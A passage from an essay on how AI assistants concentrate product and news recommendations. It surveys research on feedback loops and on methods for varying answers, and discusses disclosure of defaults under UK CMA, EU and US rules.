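The speed of retraining may matter too. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which people repeatedly average their neighbours' beliefs with an AI system's answer, and the system learns from people's current beliefs. If the system updates too quickly, it mostly returns beliefs it has already shaped, and no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn across different social networks. Slower updates can help,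 as can using several systems that each serve one community or topic. Replacing those systems with a single global one makes beliefs less accurate on at least one topic.

When an assistant searches the web, its earlier answers can also influence its later ones without any retraining. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) asked each model a question ten times using real web pages, had it turn one of its answers into an article, added the article to the pages and asked again. In the most realistic version, a search tool chose passages from the growing collection. Across 742 comparison questions, the share where all ten answers named exactly the same items rose from 7% to 74%.

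Chance partly determined which items survived, and repeated runs produced different winners. In answers about the best streamers on the video site Twitch, one streamer went from appearing in half of them to appearing in all of them, while another who had appeared often dropped out. The models also cited their own articles more often than other pages of similar quality, which made the answers narrow faster.

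This shows that the loop can happen, but the conditions were extreme. The same model wrote every new article from its own answer to the same question, and nobody added new human writing. Druck and Smith, who work for a marketing company, also found that a detector classified 42.7% of the pages ChatGPT cited for their questions in June 2026 as wholly or partly AI-written, up from 38.9% in January. Most of those questions compared products or other named options. A page written with AI also may not repeat ChatGPT's answer.

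There is little evidence from real use. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) found that the variety of concepts in logged chatbot conversations fell when some new model versions were released, and describes this as partial support for a feedback loop. But a change in who used the chatbot, or what they used it for, could produce the same pattern.

### Reasons to expect smaller or opposite effects

Assistants can spread demand across brands even when their recommendations are more concentrated than the market. If three brands have market shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the market's HHI is 3,800. If an assistant recommends the smallest brand 60% of the time and the others 20% each, its recommendations have an HHI of 4,400. With qf at 0.1, the market shares become 47%, 29% and 24%, and the market's HHI falls to 3,626. Parikh's finding that models name Nike but pick Brooks suggests this happens in some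 markets. But this helps only the smaller brands that assistants choose, and Iannelli and Ai found no reliable sign that a recommendation has more effect when the brand is less familiar.

Defaults also change, as when a newer Claude model switched to a newer database tool, so today's favourites may not last. But a market can stay concentrated even if the leading brand changes.

People can also correct bad advice. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues of a known problem with copying. Copying is easier than learning for oneself, but a population that copies a lot ends up no better off, because fewer people notice when the world changes. The problem remained when people could copy from an AI system, but disappeared when they could override the AI and learn for themselves after a failure. This protection should work well when an AI recommends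 shoes that hurt, but less well when it gives a one-sided account of a dispute, because the reader may never find out what the account left out.

Older gatekeepers were concentrated too. Peterson notes that critics once worried that a few television channels would make everyone's views alike. After US radio's payola scandals, in which record companies paid for airplay, new rules moved the choice of music from many individual DJs to central music directors. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) says that relying on a few language models concentrates control over knowledge "once again". A narrow assistant could therefore still offer more variety than the shop, channel or search page it replaces. For British news, however, Nielsen's rough comparison suggests that assistants offer less variety than older online routes.

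## Ways to vary the answers, and what they cost

A company that wants its assistant to give more varied answers has to decide what should vary. More variety can mean showing each user more options, giving different users different answers, having competing assistants favour different products, or fitting each answer to the user's needs. These aims can conflict. Suppose 100 people ask for a running shoe without saying where they run. Sixty run on roads, where only shoes A and B are suitable, and forty run on trails, where only shoes C and D are suitable.

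| Way of answering | Shoes each user sees | Shoes named across all users | Users whose first shoe suits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always name A | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| List all four, with A first | 4 | 4 | 60% |
| Pick one at random for each user | 1 | 4 | 50% |
| Two equally popular assistants, one always naming A and the other C | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Ask about terrain, then name A or C | 1 | 2 | 100% |

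An assistant that chooses at random recommends all four shoes, but its choices suit fewer people than the single default does. An assistant that asks about terrain gives everyone a suitable shoe, although it never recommends B or D. If all 100 people ran on roads, it would recommend shoe A to all of them, and an audit would find no variety in its answers.

### Asking before answering

Shopping assistants often recommend a product and then add a question. Asking first lets the reply change the recommendation. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as the improvement it makes possible:

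V(a) = E_o[max_y E(U(y) | a, o)] − max_y E(U(y))

Here, a is the question, o is the user's reply, y is the assistant's answer and U(y) is how useful y is to the user. In the shoe example, the best answer suits 60% of users if the assistant doesn't ask about terrain and 100% if it does, so the question adds 40 percentage points. A question about colour adds nothing if the reply wouldn't change the recommendation.

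Researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to ask useful questions about the images users wanted it to create. They removed details from long image descriptions and rewarded the model for recovering them from a simulated user. They tested it with 76 people in 456 sessions. People matched a reference image better with the trained model than with the original, and they answered fewer questions. Asking fewer questions matters because people tire of answering them. In the shopping test *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), each question uses up some of the shopper's patience, and a rejected purchase uses up twice as much.

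Asking users what they want works only if they know. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The paper also tested shopping agents on simulated customers who started with only a few preferences. The test was strict, since an agent scored only if its five recommendations included one particular item and the customer picked it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% when given all the preferences at the start, but 27.6% when it had five turns of conversation to help the customer discover them.

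Asking people questions first can also make them less careful with the answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement.

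| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance is reasonable, because answers that followed the questions fitted people's preferences better. But people pointed out only 23% of the errors in the parts of the decision they had been asked about, compared with 37% of errors elsewhere in the answer. An assistant that asks about installation could therefore make a buyer less likely to notice that the installation date is too late.

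### Several answers to one request

A list leaves the final choice to the user. It can also help brands that aren't listed first, since Iannelli and Ai found that a brand's position in an answer made almost no difference to later searches for it. The list needs reasons that distinguish the options, such as "C grips mud well but wears out quickly on roads". In tests by Saracay and colleagues, agents sometimes found the right item but left out or misdescribed its features, so the simulated customer couldn't recognise it.

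A company can also ask the model for several answers and show the user only one. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask a model for say five answers and the probability of each. A program can then draw one of the five according to those probabilities. The draw has to happen outside the model because models are poor at choosing randomly, even when told to.

The method builds on the theory that raters' taste for familiar text narrows a model's answers. Among equally good answers, the theory predicts

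p_trained(y) ∝ p_base(y)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is how strongly raters prefer familiar text, and β is how strongly training keeps the model close to its original probabilities. If γ is 3, two equally good answers with base probabilities of 60% and 40% end up at 77% and 23%. The researchers estimated α at about 0.6 from 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Asking for a list of answers with probabilities is a different request, and the most typical response to it is a varied list.

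The table averages results over several models from 2024 and 2025. Variety is 100 minus the average percentage similarity between answers. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored the answers' quality.

| Task | One answer per request: variety / quality | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 / 61.9 | 18.3 / 61.2 | 21.9 / 61.0 |
| Stories | 22.2 / 59.3 | 29.6 / 56.9 | 34.7 / 56.5 |
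| Jokes | 30.0 / 84.0 | 58.8 / 82.8 | 62.5 / 82.8 |

Quality fell by one to three points. *Verbalized Sampling* reports up to 2.1 times the variety as its headline result, but the plain list, without probabilities, achieved 59% to 89% of the gain in variety. The probabilities therefore add less than the headline result might suggest. Having the model reason before it listed the poems raised variety to 25.8 and quality to 64.7. Asking for another joke each time, in the same conversation, gave a variety of 57.6 with no loss of quality.

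Users can get more variety by asking a model only for answers that it gives a probability below 1%. This does no harm with jokes. With products, the stated probability reflects how typical an answer is, not whether the product suits the buyer, and models may rarely mention a shoe because it is bad.

### Rankings that depend less on order

Since telling a model to ignore position leaves most of the bias in place, the remedies change the procedure instead.

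A method called PermSC shows the model the same candidates in several random orders and combines the resulting rankings. It picks the ranking that differs least from the others, measured by how many pairs of candidates are in opposite order. Suppose three shuffles produce the rankings ABC, BAC and ACB. ABC differs from each of the others by one pair, for a total of 2. BAC and ACB each have a total of 3, so the method chooses ABC.

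Qiao and colleagues compared PermSC with their own remedy, a model trained on lists with evenly spread positions. An ordinary ranking model using PermSC needed six to eight orders, and so six to eight times as many runs, to reach its best result. The retrained model, using one order at a time, beat the ordinary model with PermSC for all 20 shuffles on one set of search queries and for 17 of 20 on another.

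Averaging over different orders of the items makes answers fairer to those lower down the page, but answers then vary less from one run to the next because averaging removes the effect of the shuffle. Shuffling once per user, without averaging, makes answers vary more, but users then get different answers for a reason that has nothing to do with them.

Another remedy is to score each item separately and sort by score, so the order of the candidates can't affect the ranking. In *Reasoning to Rank* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a 3-billion-parameter model reads a shopper's history and one product, writes out its reasoning and gives a score. The researchers tested it on lists of 20 items that included one the shopper had chosen, and compared it with the much larger DeepSeek-R1, which saw the whole list at once. They graded the rankings from 0 to 1, with higher grades for placing the chosen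 item nearer the top.

| Data | Items scored separately | DeepSeek-R1, whole list |
|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments | 0.564 | 0.512 |
| Films and TV | 0.581 | 0.619 |
| Video games | 0.596 | 0.561 |
| Advertising platform | 0.818 | 0.500 |

The small model was trained specifically for this task and DeepSeek-R1 was not, so the table can't show how much of the gain comes from separate scoring. For video games, the improvement over conventional recommendation systems was largest for items that rarely appeared in the training data, which suggests the method could help lesser-known products. The method requires 20 pieces of reasoning instead of one, and the scores still changed when the researchers shuffled the shopper's purchase history.

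Neither remedy helps a product that never becomes a candidate, but widening the pool can, for example by merging the results of several search methods. When Qiao and colleagues merged three methods, the ordinary ranking model's average relevance score was 53.1 out of 100, compared with 52.7 for the best single method. They measured only relevance, but Wright and colleagues found that retrieval added distinct claims. The effect on brands is less certain, because Monaco and colleagues found that web search barely changed popular brands' advantage.

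### Training for variety

Developers can also reward variety during training. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) scores a group of answers by the determinant of a table of their similarities. In the simplest case, two answers with similarity s score 1 − s², which is 0 if they are identical, 0.36 if their similarity is 0.8, and 1 if they are unrelated. Rewarding both this score and quality made answers substantially more varied in meaning, without lowering their quality, on tasks that included summaries, stories and reasoning problems.

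In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), models trained with a similar combined reward gave better and more novel answers than models rewarded for quality alone. Variety can raise quality because a model that tries more kinds of answer during training has more chances to find a good one.

These results don't apply directly to recommendations, because a different story can be as good as the first, but a different insurance policy may cost more. Variety is also unwelcome when a user wants the same answer every time. *PRISM* (2026) addresses this by training models to vary their answers on demand.

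Training one model can't ensure that competing companies have different defaults, but a service that offers several models can use their differences. For *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 50 answers per request from each of 18 open models. They scored each set by adding up the quality of its distinct answers and dividing by the highest possible total. No model was best for every request. On requests from real chatbot users, the best single model scored 23.8%, and a program that predicted the best model for each request scored 26.3%. Perfect predictions would have scored 33.0%.

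The best single model gave more distinct answers than the program's choices did (42.6 against 38.1), but its answers were of lower quality on average (3.0 against 3.6). Ranking the two by number of distinct answers alone would therefore have put the worse system first.

### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can reflect people's different views on questions about values. Suppose someone asks whether their city should ban cars from its centre, and 60% of residents say yes and 40% say no.

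An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable views in one answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions the public finds acceptable. A view counts as reasonable if some evidence supports it without settling the matter, or if a large part of the population agrees with it. A steerable model answers faithfully from a perspective someone specifies, such as a shopkeeper's or an environmentalist's. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60% of that population would say yes and 40% no, about 60% of users would get a yes and 40% a no.

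These correspond to three of the four aims in the shoe example. Overton pluralism puts more options in one answer, and distributional pluralism gives different users different answers. Steerability lets an answer fit the user, so *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats personalisation as a form of steerability.

Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey, but it produces odd advice, because the resident who asks about the car ban would get one side of the argument, chosen at random. The company would also have to decide whose opinions to match, and if a harmful view were common, the model would repeat it often. Steerability gives users more control, but someone still has to decide which perspectives to allow. A model told to answer as a member of some group may produce a stereotype, and a reader who always chooses their own side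 may never see a good argument for the other.

Overton pluralism seems the best fit for a reader who wants to understand a dispute, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to answer this way. Such answers have to be longer, though, and they can create false balance by giving a weak position the same space as a strong one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has, but note that models in 2024 struggled to do this accurately.

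### When random choice is cheap

Choosing at random does more harm when some options are much worse than others. Suppose 90% of buyers are happy with shoe A, 89% with shoe B, and 60% with shoe C. If an assistant recommends A to all 1,000 buyers, 900 will be happy. If it picks A or B with equal chances for each buyer, about 895 will be happy, 5 fewer. If it picks A or C the same way, about 750 will be happy, 150 fewer than if it always recommended A.

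An assistant can avoid most of the larger loss by giving better products a higher chance of being chosen. It can set those chances with the rule that models use to choose words, using satisfaction in place of the token scores. The table uses a temperature of 5 percentage points.

| Choice | Chance of the worse shoe | Happy buyers lost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A or B, equal chances | 50% | 5 |
| A or B, weighted | 45% | 4.5 |
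| A or C, equal chances | 50% | 150 |
| A or C, weighted | 0.2% | 0.7 |

With these weights, B gets 45% of the recommendations instead of none, and the number of happy buyers falls by fewer than five in 1,000. But the assistant needs reliable estimates of satisfaction. If C's seller has bought fake reviews that make it look as if 89% of buyers are happy with the shoe, the assistant will recommend C almost half the time.

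Random choice also makes an assistant less predictable. A coding agent that picked a database at random in every session could leave one project with two databases, so it should pick once and keep that choice. Likewise, an assistant should stay with the product it picked when a shopper returns the next day to ask about it. Auditors would need more repeats to measure a system that varies on purpose, and a company could dismiss a real bias as part of the randomness.

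Even a well-designed random draw treats two people differently for no reason that either would recognise. Neither has much to complain about if one is recommended shoe A and the other shoe B. But if they asked for insurance and one policy costs £200 more for the same cover, the person recommended that policy loses £200 and gains nothing from the extra variety across all users.

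## Disclosing defaults: company practice, rules and arguments

A company can also leave its assistant's answers as they are and tell people more about them. It could disclose which publishers it pays for content, who advertises with it, and whether either affects an answer. It could explain its ranking criteria, the rules its assistant uses to choose among pages or products. Or it could publish results, such as how often the assistant recommends each brand and how those shares changed with a new model. A shoemaker that reads only the criteria may learn nothing about how often the assistant recommends its shoes. If it reads only the results, it could see that its share fell from 20% to 5% without learning why.

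### A one-page disclosure

This is what a disclosure for running shoes could look like, with invented numbers.

| Item | Requests for a running shoe, with no other details |
|---|---|
| Test | 40 wordings, 50 runs each, in the app with web search available, first week of November |
| First recommendation | Brooks 58%, ASICS 17%, Nike 9%, others 16% |
| Margin of error for Brooks | ±8 percentage points |
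| Previous model | Brooks 41% |
| Effect of added details | "For trails": Brooks 12%. "Under £60": Brooks 20% |
| Sources | Three review sites supply 45% of citations |
| Payments | No shoe company pays for a place in the answer. One of the three review sites has a licensing deal |
| Company's own products | None in this category |

The margin of error depends mainly on the number of wordings, because answers to the same wording tend to agree. If all 2,000 answers were independent, the margin would be about 2 points. If Brooks's share has a standard deviation of 25 points across the 40 wordings, the standard error is 25/√40, or about 4 points, and the 95% margin is about 8. The margin for a difference between two such tests would be about 11 points, so a rise from 41% to 58% is unlikely to be due to chance.

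The row on added details replaces a written reason for the single answer, because Jinadu and colleagues found that an assistant's own explanation is a poor guide to its choice. A company can learn more by changing one detail at a time and reporting what happens.

### What companies publish now

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. In the December 2025 version, OpenAI tells the models not to steer users towards the models' own agenda, whether by selective emphasis or by leaving out viewpoints. On disputed topics, they should give each view attention in proportion to how widely accepted and well supported it is.

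Anthropic addresses influence at scale more directly in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. The company notes that all copies of a model share the same weights, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. It asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to treat its reply as a policy for all of them. It also asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to be wary of promoting its own views. These principles apply better to a question about a border dispute than to one about which shoes to buy. In these versions of their documents, neither company gives its models a rule for choosing among equally good brands or commits to publishing which brands the models choose.

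Companies also publish system cards, which are reports on the testing of a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, includes a test of political even-handedness that compares the model's replies to matching requests from opposing sides. The card has no table of the shoes, databases or newspapers that the model recommends most.

Advertising policies are more specific. In January 2026, OpenAI announced its first US tests of ads in ChatGPT and said the ads would be labelled, appear below answers and not influence them. The following month, Anthropic said Claude would stay free of ads and advertisers would not influence its replies. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since announced that advertisers will be able to place ads in ChatGPT across Europe.

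Anyone can check whether an ad has a label, but only the company can properly test whether ads affect the answers. It could hide ads from a random half of users and compare the brands named in the two groups' answers. If the assistant named Nike equally often in both groups, then displaying the ads had no direct effect. The test would not detect whether the model had been trained to favour advertisers, because both groups would be using the same model.

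### UK rules for Google Search

In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has written detailed rules, but only for Google. In October 2025 it designated Google as having strategic market status in search, which means that Google has entrenched market power and a strategically significant position. A CMA official quoted in *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* (Wraight, 2026) said that Google handles more than 90% of UK searches. The status allows the CMA to impose rules called conduct requirements.

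The CMA imposed the first on 3 June 2026. The CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026) explains that Google must let any website keep its content out of AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Gemini assistant. This covers both training models and grounding, which means using the content to formulate and check an answer. Google may not rank a site lower in its ordinary results for opting out, so publishers no longer have to give up visibility in Search to stay out of AI Overviews. Most of the rule took effect on 3 December 2026. Google has three months from then to offer the control for single pages as well as whole directories.

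Google must also explain how it selects content for attribution and how it monitors whether attributions are accurate. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires attribution to be clear and accurate, but allows Google to weigh this against design and "source diversity". Publishers receive figures on how often their content appears in the AI features and how often people click on it.

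These figures don't amount to a disclosure of defaults. They combine AI Overviews with AI Mode, and each publisher sees only its own figures, so the Telegraph can't compare its share with the Guardian's. The CMA says in *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) that it has not yet seen a convincing case for more detailed figures or a special complaints process for attribution.

A second requirement, on fair ranking, takes effect on 17 December 2026. It covers unpaid results, including those inside AI Overviews and AI Mode, and where they appear relative to these features. Under the CMA's second *Notice under section 19(1)*, dated 17 June, Google must use "objective and non-discriminatory criteria". It may not consider whether a site advertises with Google, has another commercial arrangement with it or has opted out of its AI features. It must apply the same criteria to its own services as to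 equivalent ones from other companies. This last rule is directly relevant to Grossman and colleagues' finding that AI Overviews cite YouTube more often than ordinary search does, although a difference in citations alone would not prove a breach.

Google must also publish information about how it ranks results and announce important changes in advance. It must give 30 business days' notice of a change if publishers can act to limit the effect on their ranking. If they can't, it must give 15 business days' notice of any change that may significantly shift rankings and that it can explain. In *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA gives a policy against sites that hijack the browser's back button as an example of the first kind. Its examples of the second include BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2019 to interpret searches. A new model that reshuffled the sources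 in AI Overviews would probably also need 15 business days' notice.

Google must send the details to the CMA if at least 50 publishers report, within 30 business days of a change taking effect, that the change is distorting a market. A complaint that one site has merely fallen behind another doesn't count.

The rule leaves Google considerable discretion. Some companies asked the CMA to tie "objective" to standards that outsiders could verify, but the CMA decided the word was clear enough. New features can also be exempt from the ban on self-preference for up to six months. In Press Gazette's *CMA says Google rankings must be fairer and more transparent*, Eilidh Wilson of the Professional Publishers Association says this gives Google too much room to make changes with serious consequences for publishers.

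The fair ranking rule applies to the ranking of pages and does not clearly cover the brands named in an answer. Suppose an AI Overview recommends Brooks and cites a review site. The rule governs how Google ranked the review site, but the choice of Brooks may have come from the model's training. The rule does not cover paid results, the Gemini assistant or other companies' products.

In comments on the CMA's proposed UK rules, the International Center for Law & Economics argued that controls on publisher content risk distorting competition if they bind only Google. It suggested that transparency and attribution could address many of the CMA's concerns with less distortion.

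A third proposal would help people change their search provider. In the version the CMA published on 23 September 2026, Google would have to offer a choice of search services when people first use an Android phone or open Chrome, and prompt them to choose again every year. AI assistants could be among the options. Any provider on the list would have to attribute publishers' content fairly, which would extend that duty to companies other than Google.

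The choice screen itself needs a default order. According to OpenAI's response to the consultation, the CMA's January design had about twelve providers, five chosen by popularity and seven at random, with an update every six months. The September design also has twelve places. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* that people using Chrome on a computer or an iPhone would not be able to skip the screen and would try their choice for at least a week.

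KGI (2026), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, told the CMA that choice screens alone have failed to change market conditions in Europe. Switching assistants also does little to change a default that several of them share. The CMA was still analysing responses in early November and had said it expected to decide by the end of the year.

### EU and US law

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT's search a very large online search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Search Engine Journal puts ChatGPT search at about 159.1 million. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo an independent audit at least once a year, and share data with regulators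 and approved researchers.

The act names harm to media pluralism as a systemic risk. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI should therefore assess how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility. Product recommendations are a less obvious systemic risk, though the act also mentions consumer protection. OpenAI will also have to publish a repository of the ads it shows. None of these duties requires OpenAI to publish a table of the brands or outlets that ChatGPT favours.

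The act is less clear about answers that ChatGPT gives without searching. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, and the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function could count as a related system, which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment. If it doesn't count, the rules could cover a shoe recommendation only when the model ran a search.

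The EU's Digital Markets Act, which limits the conduct of the largest platforms, does not yet apply to ChatGPT. The act already restricts Google Search, and among other things bans Google from ranking its own services more favourably. Generative AI is not one of the act's listed services, but search engines are. Vermeulen and Lemoine therefore think ChatGPT could come under the act if OpenAI meets the act's tests of size and market position.

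The United States has no comparable federal rule about how assistants rank sources or products. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, and the commission has long told search engines to distinguish ads from ordinary results. A company could be acting deceptively if it falsely promised that ads didn't affect its answers, or if it hid a payment for a recommendation. But a company that takes no payment and makes no misleading claim generally has no duty to reveal that its assistant names Brooks 58% of the time.

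### Nutrition labels for news

The think tank IPPR argues that AI companies make "invisible editorial choices" about the news people see. It wants the UK government to require standard labels listing the sources behind an AI answer, as a food label lists ingredients. According to Digital Watch's *AI news needs 'nutrition labels', UK think tank says*, IPPR also called for a licensing system that would let publishers negotiate payment. OpenAI responded that its products highlight sources and link to publishers, and that careful design can strengthen trust in online information.

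Links address only part of IPPR's concern. A reader who sees one link to the Guardian can check that article, but can't tell whether the Guardian appears in 5% of ChatGPT's news answers or 58%, or whether it has a deal with OpenAI. A useful label would need to show the overall pattern, for example by giving the leading outlet's share of news citations and marking the outlets the company pays. It could also list major outlets that block the company's crawler, since readers could otherwise mistake the BBC's absence for a judgement about its quality.

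Few readers may use such a label, since people rarely open the sources in an AI Overview. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels had only a small effect on what people chose. Those labels concerned payment, which people probably care about more than a newspaper's share of citations. But a label can be useful even if most people ignore it, because journalists and consumer groups can read it on their behalf. The company also has to compile the figures, and may prefer to fix the cause of an embarrassing one before publishing it.

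### Arguments over disclosure

The case for accountability is strongest when a default changes. If a new model stops choosing a brand, the brand's maker may see its sales fall without knowing why, and the AI company may not notice the change. Publishing how often each model chooses each brand would let both companies see it. The AI company might still be unable to explain the change, since a default can emerge from training without anyone choosing it, but it could investigate and say whether money or its own products had played a part.

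Disclosure could also help competition. A small firm could see that it is missing from the recommendations and check whether its website blocks crawlers. Buyers could choose an assistant whose defaults suit them. But disclosure could strengthen the leading brand, which might advertise its shoe as the one ChatGPT recommends most. An AI company could limit this effect by publishing each brand's share as a range, though this would hide small changes.

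Opponents argue that disclosure makes gaming easier, and sellers already rewrite pages to win recommendations. This is a good reason to keep some ranking signals secret. The CMA accepts this argument and does not expect Google to explain a change in a way that could help people manipulate results. The argument is weaker against publishing how often an assistant recommends each option, because sellers can already estimate this by asking the same question many times. The AI company could also game a fixed test by adjusting its assistant to the test questions, so an outside body should keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

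A related objection is that the measurements are unstable. A small change of wording can alter much of a list, and the shares may be out of date after the next update. A disclosure therefore needs a date, a model version and a margin of error. It should also focus on the first recommendation, which seems to vary less than the rest of the list. If the margin is too wide to identify a leader, the company can usefully report that it found no clear default. A company with a strong default in one country and none in another should report the two countries separately, because an average would hide the difference.

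Trade secrets are a better reason to withhold some facts than others. The price of a licensing deal and the exact weights in a ranking formula could help competitors. Google asked the CMA for permission to withhold the proxy signals behind its ranking scores. The CMA's guidance protects commercial information about a ranking change if disclosure might significantly harm Google's legitimate interests. The existence of a deal is much less sensitive, and companies often announce their deals themselves. Google has also offered to publish a version of its internal policy on arranging the results page, along with an explanation of how it presents results in AI Overviews and AI Mode. That offer suggests it can explain some of its methods without revealing the formula.

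No company could publish a page for every kind of request, and a company that chose which kinds to cover could pick those that made it look good. A regulator could instead choose a few dozen kinds based on how many people ask and how much harm a poor answer could do, which would rank insurance and news above flowers.

### Access for auditors

Researchers outside the company see only the answers, but an independent auditor could also see the pages the system retrieved, the contracts behind them and how many people ask each question. The auditor could publish the shares and conclusions but keep the formula and prices confidential.

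Suppose an assistant cites a certain newspaper in 30% of its news answers, and the assistant's company pays that newspaper. An auditor could have the company rerun the same questions with the newspaper's name and payment status hidden from the ranking system. If the share fell to 20%, at least one of those details had raised it. Hiding only the payment status would show whether that detail was responsible. The auditor would also need to check whether the deal gives the system fuller text or more articles, since this could increase citations even without a rule favouring partners.

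The Digital Services Act provides some of this access. Approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks, and other researchers, including those at nonprofits, can request data that is already public on the service. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is using the first route to investigate whether AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites. The designation gives researchers the same routes to ChatGPT's data. In the UK, Google must send the CMA regular compliance reports, and the CMA can use formal powers to demand further evidence.

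Audits have weaknesses too. An auditor who depends on the company for fees may hesitate to criticise it, and a yearly audit can miss a default that appears and disappears between audits. If the full report stays confidential, the public also has to trust the auditor's judgement. Publishing the test method and the main shares would let outsiders repeat the tests that need no special access. If their results differed greatly from the auditor's, the regulator would have a reason to look again.
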